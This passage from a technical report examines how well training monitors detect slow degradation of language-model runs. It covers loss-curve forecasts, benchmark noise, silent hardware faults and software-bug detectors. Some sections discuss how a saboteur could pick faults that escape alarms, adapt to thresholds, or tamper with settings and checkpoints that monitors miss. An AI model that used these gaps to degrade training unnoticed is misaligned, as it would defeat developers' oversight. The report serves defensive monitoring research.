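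A low threshold would produce false alarms. Other large Celerity models also left the common curve late in training, although nothing was wrong. Their training loss had improved unusually fast, while their loss on held-out text stayed on the projected path. Some runs also departed slightly from the curve early on because their learning rates took different lengths of time to reach their peak. Loss spikes can also push a curve away from the reference, sometimes for a long time. Comparing validation loss avoids the false alarms late in training. Celerity's validation curves also collapsed onto a common curve, apart from the first few checkpoints, but the team measured validation loss only once every 5% of training.

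Collapse is also harder to use during a run, because the formula includes the final loss, which isn't known yet. A team can extrapolate it from smaller runs or, as Bergsma and colleagues did, choose the value that best aligns the run with the reference between 25% and 50% of training. Alignment works for a fault that begins after the halfway point, as theirs did, but it hides some or all of the damage from a fault that began earlier. If a fault raises the loss by 1% from the first step, the alignment cancels the whole increase and the curve looks normal. If the excess grows steadily from zero to 1% over the whole run, the comparison shows only about 0.6% at the end, which is close to the error of the published curve formula.

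Extrapolating the final loss from smaller runs would preserve the missing part, but it would also bring back the forecast's error. A team therefore needs both the shape of the curve, to detect changes during the run, and an independent forecast, to detect damage that was there from the start.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Even a perfect forecast of the average run would not give the exact loss of a particular run. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. When Liu and colleagues changed only these, the losses of their small healthy runs differed by more than the required accuracy.

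van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied this variation in fifty runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Within each size, the code, settings and documents were the same and only the seed differed. Most runs ended with similar accuracy. Only two were outliers, more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both were among the ten largest models. They were also the only runs with loss spikes. In this sample, then, the seriously unlucky runs were conspicuous. That weakens bad luck as an explanation for a large shortfall on a smooth loss curve, at least for models this small.

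The researchers also tracked statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread, and used them to sort every checkpoint into one of five states. The two bad runs left the normal sequence of states long before their benchmark scores fell. But reliably predicting a run's final accuracy from these states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%). Even with complete runs, the states explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410-million-weight models, where the two outliers dominated, but only 3% among the 160-million-weight models. Weight statistics can evidently reveal an unstable run early, but it is much harder to detect ordinary differences in quality with them.

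Comparing individual answers between runs would not help much either, because two equally good models can disagree on many questions. On two science benchmarks, agreement between healthy runs of the same size settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models, because few developers can afford to repeat a long run. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens. K2-Horizon's largest model has more than fifty times as many weights.

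### What benchmark scores can show

Benchmark scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next, even in a healthy run. In *Signal and Noise*, the accuracy of a one-billion-weight model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points in the last 30 checkpoints. If the scatter is bell-shaped and independent, its standard deviation is about 0.4 points. A one-point drop between two checkpoints would then be unremarkable, but a two-point drop would be suspicious. Averaging ten checkpoints before and ten after the drop would make even a one-point drop clear. Collecting the later ten would take about 10,000 more steps if checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, as in the 13-billion-weight run that the paper analyses.

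That calculation is for a sudden drop. Slow degradation may only make scores rise less than they should, so the team needs to know what score to expect. The table shows how difficult that is for OLMo 2's 13-billion-weight model. The middle column gives the error, converted into percentage points, of a forecast in *Signal and Noise* that used models with one billion weights or fewer. The last column is a rough estimate of how much lower the score would be if the run wasted a quarter of its compute. It uses scores that Bergsma and colleagues collected for the 13- and 32-billion-weight versions, which differ in compute by a factor of 2.8. It assumes accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

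| Benchmark | Forecast error (points) | Drop from wasting a quarter of the compute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 6.4 | 0.9 |

SocialIQA is the only benchmark where the forecast error is smaller than the expected drop, and that may be luck, because another forecast in the same paper missed SocialIQA by 2% to 3%, or 1.0 to 1.6 points. By the same rough estimate, a model that scores one point too low on HellaSwag has lost about a third of its compute. These numbers are approximate because they come from single runs that the two papers scored slightly differently. Still, they suggest that a modest loss of compute is hard to detect with general benchmarks.

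Which benchmarks are useful also depends on how far training has progressed, because a score cannot fall while the model is still guessing. In the *PolyPythias* runs, models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, but all sizes up to 410 million weights were still guessing on ARC Challenge at the end. *Signal and Noise* compares the spread in scores among 25 models trained on different data with the noise between checkpoints. For models with one billion weights, the spread was 28 times the noise on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and 21 times on ARC Easy. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, it was only 1.2 times, so even the gap between the best and worst training data was barely larger than the noise. Early in a run, a drop of one or two points would therefore show mainly on easier knowledge questions. Mathematics and programming scores become useful only when the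 model can solve a fair share of the problems, and even then they can drop sharply but temporarily, as K2-Horizon's did.

Bits per byte is less noisy because it changes gradually with the model's probabilities instead of jumping between right and wrong. It raised the ratio of spread to noise from 1.2 to 7 on GSM8K and from 2 to 42 on MBPP, a programming benchmark. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast from scale because it depends partly on how much probability the model gives to the wrong choices. Bits per byte removes this difficulty. But switching to bits per byte increased the forecast error on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, from 7.6% to 27.8%.

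Dropping unreliable questions can also reduce noise. *Signal and Noise* found that 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, separated models better than the whole test did, though monitoring only those subjects would leave the others unchecked.

### Forecasting an unfamiliar run

Developers often change the architecture, the data and the scale together when they train a new frontier model. Each change weakens the comparison with earlier runs, and when all three change, it is hard to say how large the forecast error should be. Bergsma and colleagues tested collapse only with the AdamW optimizer and a single pass through the data. They caution that the pattern may change with repeated data, other optimizers or a new data mixture late in training, like K2-Horizon's. They suggest comparing validation loss on fixed text instead when the mixture changes.

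These uncertainties also provide an innocent explanation for almost any disappointing result. When Bergsma and colleagues scaled models with μP, a method for adjusting settings to a model's width, the losses did not fit a standard scaling law well. They concluded that settings tuned for one depth had transferred poorly to others, which is plausible, and nothing suggests interference. But a team whose run had been sabotaged could easily reach the same conclusion, because a missed forecast alone does not show whether the forecast or the run was wrong.

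Comparing a large run with smaller ones can also miss a fault that they share. Celerity's 500-million-weight model was a useful reference because the fault had not distorted its curve. If the same code had damaged every size in proportion, all the curves would still have collapsed, and the scaling law would have correctly predicted the damaged loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest using collapse to find improvements that lower the reducible loss by the same factor at every size. The same mathematics applies to a fault that raises it by the same factor at every size.

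A stable recipe reduces these problems considerably. When Bergsma and colleagues replaced μP with CompleteP, which adjusts settings for depth as well as width, the losses of models of different sizes lay close to a single scaling law. A team that has used one recipe for several models also knows how large its earlier forecast errors were. If those errors were around 0.3% and the next run misses by 1%, forecast error is a much less convincing explanation. But this record takes several runs to build, and each change to the recipe makes it less relevant.

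Reference runs also take fairly little compute. At the same number of tokens per weight, a model one-tenth the size needs one-tenth of the data and about 1% of the compute, so a team could run several. At least one would have to use independently maintained code and separately prepared data to expose a fault in shared code or data. That independence makes the comparison somewhat less precise. When Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with earlier models that used different data and a different architecture, the curves still collapsed, but only loosely.

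## Experiments with faulty hardware and injected computing errors

A training team can only roughly forecast the loss a healthy run would have reached. Researchers who study faulty hardware can measure it exactly by training the same model twice, once on sound machines and once with a fault. They can then treat the difference between the two runs as the damage and check whether the usual signals showed it. These experiments are some of the closest controlled tests of slow degradation, although the faults are accidental or random.

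These experiments study silent data corruption (unreported hardware errors), which occurs regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training the Gemini models. It also cites Meta, which attributed six unplanned interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 processors. Meta's figure covers only corruption that interrupted the run and that engineers traced, so the true number could be higher. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a diagnosis system at ByteDance that dealt with 40 incidents. Defects often appeared only as chips aged, and devices that passed general stress tests could still fail on particular training data.

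### Training on fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues, at Harvard and Amazon, obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they returned wrong results. Some had become faulty only after use in training. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and used software that runs every operation in a fixed order. Healthy machines then produced identical numbers, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

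They first looked at individual calculations, replacing each wrong result with the one from a healthy machine before the error could spread. Twelve of the fifteen machines made errors in this test. On eight of those twelve, fewer than one value in 200,000 was wrong on average. On the worst machine, almost 3% of values were wrong in one type of calculation. A single wrong value could be off by a factor of more than a hundred. The errors came in bursts, with long stretches without errors between them.

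Next they let errors build up within one training step and compared the resulting gradients:

relative error = ‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖

The largest relative error in the gradient at any step was 5.1% for the worst machine and 0.8% for the median machine. A gradient-norm monitor would register an even smaller change. If the error's direction is unrelated to that of the correct gradient, the two are nearly perpendicular, as unrelated directions typically are in a space with billions of dimensions. A 5.1% error then multiplies the gradient's length by √(1 + 0.051²), an increase of about 0.13%, and turns it by about three degrees.

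Finally, the researchers left the errors uncorrected and trained a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps on each pair. The loss curves from the faulty machines were nearly identical to the healthy curve, but their weights moved steadily away from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors until about step 450, and its weights then quickly began to drift like the others. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although the error rates differed enormously. The researchers conclude that the errors only set off the divergence and that the training process drives most of it, because two runs that differ at all go on to follow different paths.

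Weights can differ without making the model worse, so the loss curves may have matched because no quality was lost. But the test could have missed a modest loss of quality. The paper shows the agreement only in plots, where a gap of a few thousandths of a nat would be hard to see, and gives no figure for the remaining difference. The experiment also covered only the first 2.5% of the planned learning-rate schedule, and the learning rate was still rising to its peak for 2,000 of the 2,500 steps.

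### Invisible faults were mostly harmless

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues tested model quality directly. They used each of the fifteen faulty machines to fine-tune (further train) an existing model, Mistral-7B, on each of six question-answering tasks. In 28 of the 90 runs, the resulting model gave exactly the same answers as its counterpart trained on a healthy machine.

The other models gave some different answers. To measure how much difference is normal, the researchers trained another model for each task on a healthy machine, with the examples in a different random order. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the new order changed 6.7% of the answers, while the faulty machines changed at most 6.2%, apart from one that failed completely. On a mathematics task, the new order changed 57% and the faults at most 42%. On science questions, six faulty machines changed more answers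 than the new order did, up to 21% compared with 15%, but none of the fifteen scored below the healthy machine.

Most of these faults, then, affected the model no more than an ordinary change of random seed. If a monitor's purpose is to protect the model's quality, failing to flag such a fault isn't really a miss. The mathematics scores leave a little doubt, because one machine's model scored 2.8 points below the healthy one. The alternative order shifted the score by 1.6 points, and a single alternative run isn't enough to show whether 2.8 is unusual.

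The serious failures were obvious. One machine produced models with zero accuracy on two of the six tasks, which any evaluation would expose. On CosmosQA, its training loss spiked near the end of the run, too late for the model to recover. Two other machines had spikes in the middle of training on the same task, but their final models were about as good as usual. None of the machines clearly produced a substantially worse model with a smooth loss curve, which is the result that matters most for slow sabotage.

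One machine, however, consistently corrupted calculations and gradients but never caused a loss spike. Ma and colleagues point out that by the time a spike appears, errors may already have affected the run for an unknown period. Even when those earlier errors did little harm, they make diagnosis harder because the team doesn't know which checkpoints are clean.

### Checking the arithmetic

The researchers also tried to detect the errors directly with a checksum method, which compares the result of a large calculation with a second calculation that takes less compute and should agree with it. The method raised frequent alarms on only one of the faulty machines. It also raised false alarms on healthy machines at the lower numerical precision common in training, because normal rounding errors were larger than the method allows for.

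Checking for errors could also make them less frequent. One machine made errors at every step when the researchers checked its results once per step, but very rarely when they checked each calculation. This is probably because frequent checks leave the processors less busy, and some defects appear only under heavy load. A diagnostic test that slows a machine down may therefore miss a defect that causes errors in normal use.

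Ma and colleagues suggest recomputation instead. At each step, a spare group of processors would repeat the work of a different group and compare the gradients. Google used spare machines in a similar way for Gemini. With 1,000 groups, the spare adds 0.1% to the hardware and checks each group once every 1,000 steps. A group that makes errors at every step would be caught within 1,000 steps, but one that makes errors at one step in a hundred would take about 100,000 steps to catch on average. Rare errors could therefore go undetected for a long time, although they would also do less harm.

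Copies of the model have to be compared before the system combines their gradients. Engineers at the AI company Adept recommended comparing checksums of the weights across copies. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that this doesn't catch an error that has already entered the combined gradient. Every copy then receives the same wrong update, so the checksums match.

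### How damage grows with the fault rate

Because real faulty machines are scarce and researchers can't control when they fail, many studies inject faults artificially. An early example is *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems* (2023), by He, Hutton and colleagues. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, it found that intermittent faults can silently corrupt training and degrade convergence, meaning the model improves more slowly or settles at a worse result. Slow degradation was therefore a known outcome of hardware faults before the recent work on language models. He, Hutton and colleagues proposed rewinding the run whenever a gradient exceeded a fixed bound. Altenbernd and colleagues object that healthy gradients can also reach extreme values, and that such a rule can't distinguish harmful corruption from harmless noise. Ma and colleagues add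 that the models studied were small and the tasks were unlike language-model training.

Altenbernd and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin altered individual calculations on a single processor while training language models. The table gives the loss on held-out text for a model with 60 million weights after 1,000 steps. They ran each condition with ten random seeds, and the loss in runs without altered calculations averaged 4.30 ± 0.006 nats.

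| Fault frequency | Final loss (nats) | Excess over clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 | 3.08 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 | 0.47 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 | 0.03 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 | none measurable |

At the fault rate in the last row, a run of 1,000 steps contains one fault on average. In the other three rows, the excess is 0.003 to 0.005 nats per fault, and a single fault that did the same damage couldn't be distinguished from the variation between seeds. So the experiment doesn't show that a fault every 1,000 steps is harmless in a run of several hundred thousand steps. The effect on a run that long depends on how fully training recovers between faults.

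The third row is the most relevant to monitoring. The excess loss of 0.03 nats is five times the variation between clean runs, so a team with ten clean runs for comparison would easily notice it. A team with only a forecast might not, because the forecast errors of 0.4% and 1.03% in *Signal and Noise* would be 0.017 and 0.044 nats at this loss, and the second is larger than the excess.

Faults did much more harm in a set of longer runs. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. They chose the types of fault that had done the most harm in earlier tests. The final loss rose by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 nats respectively, or about 2% to 4%. Runs without faults reached the same losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. By that comparison, the faults wasted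 30% to 40% of the training, or 30 to 40 steps per fault.

In these runs too, an excess loss of a few percent corresponded to a large share of the compute. But the excess was well above the published forecast errors, and the same kinds of fault typically caused bumps in the loss or jumps in the gradient norm, which was normally about 2 but exceeded 100 in some tests. An engineer watching the dashboard would have known that something was wrong, though perhaps not the cause, so these runs don't show that such damage is hard to notice.

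Gradient clipping limited the damage from corrupted gradients. In one test without clipping, a single corrupted gradient made one of the optimizer's running averages infinite, and the model stopped learning. With clipping, the loss spiked repeatedly but training continued. But if the gradient norm becomes infinite, the scaling factor c/‖g‖ becomes zero, and the step discards everything learned from that batch. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that on a large cluster, one faulty machine could waste the work of all the others for that step. They did not test this because all their experiments used one processor.

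In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) accept that training can often absorb an isolated error because so many correct updates follow it, but they doubt that this applies to a permanent defect, which can repeat the same kind of error throughout a run. They simulated defects in a detailed model of an Nvidia chip, recorded the resulting error patterns, and replayed them in 7,664 training runs. The models generally withstood infrequent faults, but the effect varied greatly with the part of the chip and the number format, and some combinations made training fail even at moderate fault rates. The average effect of a random fault is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. The runs averaged roughly an hour and a half of computing each, about 11,500 hours in total, so they were very short compared with production training.

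### An alarm on the size of the updates

Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector, based on the observation that a corrupted gradient does harm only through the change it makes to the weights. AdamW, the optimizer, stands between the two and can shrink or prolong the effect. The detector therefore measures the typical size of the update in each group of weights and takes the largest value, R. It raises an alarm if

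|R(now) − R(previous step)| > μ / (α × √ΔG)

Here μ is the average step-to-step change in R during the early warm-up phase, ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. The researchers set α to 0.05, so R has to change by more than 20 times μ to trigger an alarm if the norm rises by 1, and by more than 10 times μ if it rises by 4. An infinite or invalid norm always triggers an alarm.

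After an alarm, the software repeats the step. A healthy machine should produce the same update again, while a machine with an intermittent fault will probably produce a different one. A false alarm therefore adds only one repeated step, and no human has to investigate it. Raising α catches more harmful updates but also repeats more healthy steps. With α at 0.05, the clean runs produced no false alarms. In the 10,000-step experiments, the detector brought the loss back to the clean value at all three model sizes. However, the researchers switched off the fault during each repeated step, and a real defect might persist.

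They measured a slowdown of about 1%. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on other models and measured 11% to 12%. That paper promotes a rival system, and its version of the detector may have been less efficient, but a team should measure the slowdown on its own software before relying on the 1% figure. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues), by a group partly at ByteDance, also says that existing methods either add too much overhead or are too inaccurate for large language-model runs.

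### Temporary and lasting damage

The Berlin detector assumes that harmful faults cause sudden large changes. Xia and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Huawei, tested whether that is true. For each fault, they compared the loss with that of a clean run and recorded two numbers:

largest temporary change = the maximum of (faulty loss − clean loss) at any step after the first fault

lasting change = (faulty loss − clean loss) at the final step

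The two measures ranked faults differently. Some faults caused a large jump in the loss, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Others changed the loss only modestly at the time but left the largest difference at the end. The same happened when the researchers made faults rarer or injected them into another part of the model. Nearly every invisible fault on the faulty machines was harmless, but these results make that finding less reassuring. A team that chooses incidents to investigate by the size of the loss spike could pick the wrong ones.

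To judge which differences were real, the researchers repeated clean runs from the same checkpoint. In two models with about 130 million weights, final losses differed by at most 0.0005 and 0.0004 nats, though the gaps at individual steps reached 0.009 and 0.003. The final differences are far smaller than those Liu and colleagues found between seeds, because only small variations in the arithmetic separated these runs.

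A short paired run can therefore be a very precise reference. Suppose a team resumes from an old checkpoint and repeats 1,000 steps with the same data on other hardware, and the variation is as small as in these experiments. A fault that adds a millionth of a nat per step, like the drift in the earlier illustration, would open a gap of 0.001 nats, about twice the largest final difference between clean runs. For a run as long as K2-Horizon's, the test would use about 0.2% of the compute. However, large clusters may not be this repeatable, and the clean comparisons lasted fewer than 1,000 steps. The test would also reveal only faults that were active during the repeated steps and absent from the other hardware.

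Xia and colleagues then compared their protection system with existing alarms on two larger models, based on Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). They injected 813 faults over 814 steps. Small faults corrupted 10 values each, and large ones corrupted 100,000. The table shows the lasting increase in loss.

| Protection | Small faults, Llama / Qwen (nats) | Large faults, Llama / Qwen (nats) | Slowdown, Llama / Qwen |
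|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 / 0.023 | training failed | none |
| Check for invalid numbers | 0.017 / 0.023 | 0.118 / 0.127 | about 0% |
| Loss-spike alarm | 0.017 / 0.022 | 0.115 / 0.125 | about 0% |
| Update-size detector of Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.011 / 0.014 | 0.005 / 0.004 | 12% / 11% |
| TrainSDC | less than 0.0001 | 0.0006 / 0.0006 | 2% / 7% |

The loss-spike alarm, a kind of monitor most teams already have, kept training from failing under large faults but removed almost none of the damage from small ones. The update-size detector did better, but small faults still left two to four times as much lasting damage as large ones, presumably because the large ones set off the alarm and the software then corrected them. The alarm missed more of the small faults even though none of the faults were designed to stay below a threshold.

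TrainSDC nearly matched a clean run in both cases, but not mainly because of better alarms. It repeats a small part of the calculation, compares machines with one another, and rescales numbers so that a random error is more likely to shrink a value than enlarge it. When the faults were small, the alarms caught only 43% of the errors they were meant to catch on the Llama model and 41% on the Qwen model. Rescaling alone, which detects nothing, cut the lasting damage to 0.0003 and 0.0011 nats. For small random errors, making training less sensitive worked better than trying to detect each one.

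The alarms went off by mistake once in 1,628 clean steps. At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps would have nearly 300 false alarms. That would be too many for an engineer to investigate individually, but repeating a step after each one would add almost no computation.

### From random faults to deliberate ones

Most random faults do little damage, but a saboteur could look for the ones that do more. The average damage in these experiments therefore probably understates what deliberate interference could do. A saboteur who knew about an alarm could also adapt to it, which a defective chip can't do, so detection rates measured on random faults are likely to be too optimistic for sabotage. None of these studies included a saboteur, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

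Faults could do more or less damage in larger training runs than in these experiments. The largest model, Ma's, had 8 billion weights, and the longest of the language-model runs described here in detail lasted 10,000 steps, about 2% of K2-Horizon's pre-training. Longer runs give small effects more time to accumulate, but they also give a monitor more evidence. In a large cluster, one machine contributes only a small part of each gradient, so its minor errors matter less than they did when the faulty machine did all the work. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, well above those reported in production, so the 3,000 to 4,000 lost steps are not an estimate of the usual damage from hardware faults.

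Most of the alarms respond to a change from one step to the next or to a difference between machines, so a slowly growing fault that all the machines share would probably not trigger them. Recomputation can expose a defective chip no matter how slowly its errors grow, but it can't expose a badly chosen setting.

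## Tests of monitors against silent software errors

Hardware causes only a minority of silent errors. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 real cases in which engineers had established the cause. User code caused 32% of the errors, training frameworks (the shared software that runs the training) another 32%, and hardware 12%. Most of the errors produced a worse or incorrect model.

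Accidental software errors are a better stand-in for tampering than random hardware faults, because many of them repeat at every step and on every machine, as a deliberate change to code or settings could. A monitor that misses an accidental bug would also miss the same bug if a saboteur had written it.

But the 88 cases came from 70 reports in software repositories, 16 forum discussions and two industrial accounts, so somebody eventually noticed and explained every one of these errors. A saboteur could choose a change that is harder to notice. Thousands of people may use the same open-source framework and compare results, while only one team can notice a change to its private code. A saboteur could also interfere with the monitoring, which an accidental bug doesn't do. Monitors will therefore probably do worse against tampering than they did against these errors.

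### Rules that a correct run obeys

Jiang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built TrainCheck, a tool that checks training invariants instead of the loss curve. Invariants are rules that should hold throughout a correct run. One such rule is that copies of the same layer must be identical. Engineers split most layers of a large language model between processors but keep a full copy of some small layers on each one. During the training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, a bug clipped the gradients of these small layers on the first processor only, and the copies drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed.

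TrainCheck infers such rules from example programs that engineers trust. It records which functions a program calls and how its model and optimizer change, then generates candidate rules from templates. A template can require, for instance, that two values stay equal or that certain operations occur in a fixed order. TrainCheck tests each candidate against the recordings and looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

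These conditions make the rules usable. In the recordings, the rule that weights are equal on all processors failed 38 times for every time it held, because processors hold different parts of most layers. A purely statistical filter would have discarded it. The rule held when it was restricted to the layers that every processor copies in full. No example program needed more than four processors or 100 steps. Six of them can yield about 3,000 rules, which the team cut to 100 by concentrating on software that is less tested or more likely to change.

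During a real run, TrainCheck adds recording code to the relevant functions and stores a hash of each array of numbers. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any value in the array changes. This typically slowed training by less than 2%, although some toy models took up to 1.6 times as long per step.

### Twenty errors and the alarms that missed them

The researchers then reproduced 20 silent errors, 14 of them from outside the original study, and compared TrainCheck with the kinds of alarm that training teams use. One alarm looked for spikes in the loss or accuracy, and another for a trend that failed to improve. A third applied standard anomaly-detection methods to the same high-level signals. The researchers also ran a corrected version of each program, because an alarm that also goes off in healthy runs is no evidence of the error.

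Together, these alarms caught two of the 20 errors. In both cases the model had stopped learning and the loss was flat, yet detection still took four epochs, or full passes through the training data. The anomaly methods raised alarms throughout training no matter how the researchers tuned them, partly because the loss falls so quickly at the start of a healthy run. TrainCheck caught 18 errors, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight.

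The comparison puts the alarms at some disadvantage. The researchers used the same alarm settings for every error, and no alarm had a forecast or a paired run to compare with. The reproductions were also small, so a slow loss of quality had little time to appear. About a third of the errors mainly caused problems outside the weight updates, such as hangs or faults in evaluation or model saving, which a training-loss alarm had little chance of catching. Detecting two out of 20 errors is still good evidence that automatic alarms on the usual curves miss most errors of this kind, but it is not an estimate of what experienced engineers would notice in a run of several months.

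TrainCheck also raises false alarms. On 63 programs without known bugs, the false-positive rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six example programs, and below 5% with two or three. The rate appears to be a share of rules, not programs, so a healthy program checked against 100 rules could still raise an alarm or two. In one real case, where a user's model wasn't learning, the tool reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the fault and 48 came from peculiarities of the example program, such as its dropout rate (a training setting). Jiang and colleagues found such false alarms easy to dismiss because they cluster in recognisable patterns, but a team that gets used to dismissing alarms may dismiss a real one.

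TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the software miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped too early. In the other, it saved a checkpoint with some weights missing. TrainCheck follows the model and the optimizer but not ordinary numbers in the program or temporary values inside a function, so someone could interfere with a run's settings or checkpoints in ways that TrainCheck would miss.

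Monitors did better in a larger test, though mainly on obvious faults. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into healthy models and ran a training monitor for 100 steps. The monitor checked for signs such as invalid numbers, vanishing gradients, weights that never change and a loss that doesn't fall. It caught 43% of the bugs in a first set of 103 models and 48% in a second set of 191, not counting alarms that the healthy version also triggered. It raised alarms on 23% of the healthy models in the first set and 13% in the second.

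The average combines very different detection rates for different kinds of bug. In the first set, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the cases in which the learning rate was zero or part of the network had been cut off. It caught none of the cases in which the model ignored its attention mask, which marks the tokens it should disregard, and 1% of those in which examples in a batch leaked into one another or a supposedly frozen layer kept training. The loss still falls with these last three bugs, so the usual symptoms never appear. Gwardys chose the monitor's thresholds himself and was promoting a competing tool, but different thresholds would hardly help detect bugs that don't produce those symptoms.

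His tool runs 18 checks on a single batch before training starts and caught 78% of the inserted bugs in both sets. He also examined how many real bugs such a tool could catch. It could not catch 15 of the 18 publicly available TrainCheck errors. Of 28 bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, nine were silent, and it could catch only three of those. The others were in the training loop, the data pipeline or the software that coordinates processors. Testing the model before launch takes little compute and is worthwhile, but most silent errors are in the code around the model.

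### Comparing the numbers inside one step

A team can also compare a run with a second program instead of checking it against rules. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for distributed training, in which many processors share one model. Its reference is a simpler program that trains the same small model on a single processor, which rules out errors in dividing the work.

The TTrace paper's main example is a bug in the table that converts tokens into numbers. When several processors shared the table, the software looked up some wrong entries. The faulty program's loss and gradient norm stayed close to those of the reference for thousands of steps, and the loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. TTrace found the bug in a single step, in 54 seconds. Developers treat a difference of a few percent as a sign of a bug, but this is only a rule of thumb.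 A careful statistical comparison of the two curves might have revealed the bug sooner, though it would still have needed the reference curve.

TTrace gives both programs the same starting weights and data, runs one step, and reassembles each array from the pieces on different processors. It then calculates the relative error between every intermediate array in one program and its counterpart in the other, as Ma and colleagues did for gradients on faulty machines.

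Two correct programs also differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. To measure how much difference is normal, TTrace runs the reference a second time with its input changed by about one rounding error and records how much each layer's output changes. A far larger difference between the two programs indicates a bug. In the two cases Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, the bugs caused errors around 100 times the rounding error. To locate a bug, TTrace gives each part of the network identical inputs in both programs, so only the faulty part produces a wrong result.

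The plots also suggest why the loss reacted so slowly. The wrong table entries strongly disturbed the first few layers, but the later, correct layers absorbed much of the error, and the software calculates the loss only after the last layer.

TTrace found all 11 known bugs that the team had reproduced in Nvidia's widely used training software. It also found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. A later version is called nnTrace. The method could miss a bug that appears only at full scale, because the reference model has to fit on a single device.

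At full scale, a team can compare two production runs with each other. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, look for the first operation at which two runs differ by even one bit. They reason that a fault in one operation is easily diluted in the loss or gradient norm, which summarize millions of operations. But this works only if correct runs give identical numbers, which ordinary training software doesn't guarantee. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), three healthy runs of a one-billion-weight model used the same seed, code and settings. Their weights differed after the first step, but the gradient norm didn't differ until steps 4 to 6, depending on the pair of runs, and the logged loss didn't differ until steps 7 to 26. Exact comparison therefore requires software that performs every operation in a fixed order.

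### What Amazon found in new training software

The most extensive production evidence comes from Amazon. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that validates training software before a long run and compares each part with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, it compares the tokens reaching the model with those from the official template, and the loaded weights with the released checkpoint. It also recalculates an optimizer update at high precision. Separate convergence checks use short training jobs, mostly of 100 steps, to test for crashes, stalls and instability.

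The team tested five newly released models on three frameworks and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. The table shows where they were.

| What went wrong | All problems | Silent problems | Silent problems that reference checks found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens, or loss calculated on the wrong ones | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Layers that fail under some parallel or processing settings | 14 | 6 | 5 |
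| Failures at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost or wrong optimizer updates | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong state after resuming | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors in converting checkpoints | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Jobs on several machines that hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 29 |

Convergence checks were the first to find one silent problem, and reading the code revealed the other two. These numbers partly reflect the order of the work, because the checks that needed no training ran early. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed their convergence checks, which is a better measure. In one silent problem, the software left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was not trained to stop. This would have affected every user of the finished model.

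However, a loss curve can contain evidence of an error even when the run passes a convergence check. In one case, a conversion error swapped rows and columns in part of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the run still passed because the convergence checks test whether training is stable, not whether the loss has the right value. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have spotted the fault at the first step.

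The tests also involved further training of released models, on at most 16 machines with eight processors each. New models on recently updated frameworks probably contain more bugs than a mature training system, so the count is weak evidence of how common such faults are in a frontier run.

### Two faults in detail

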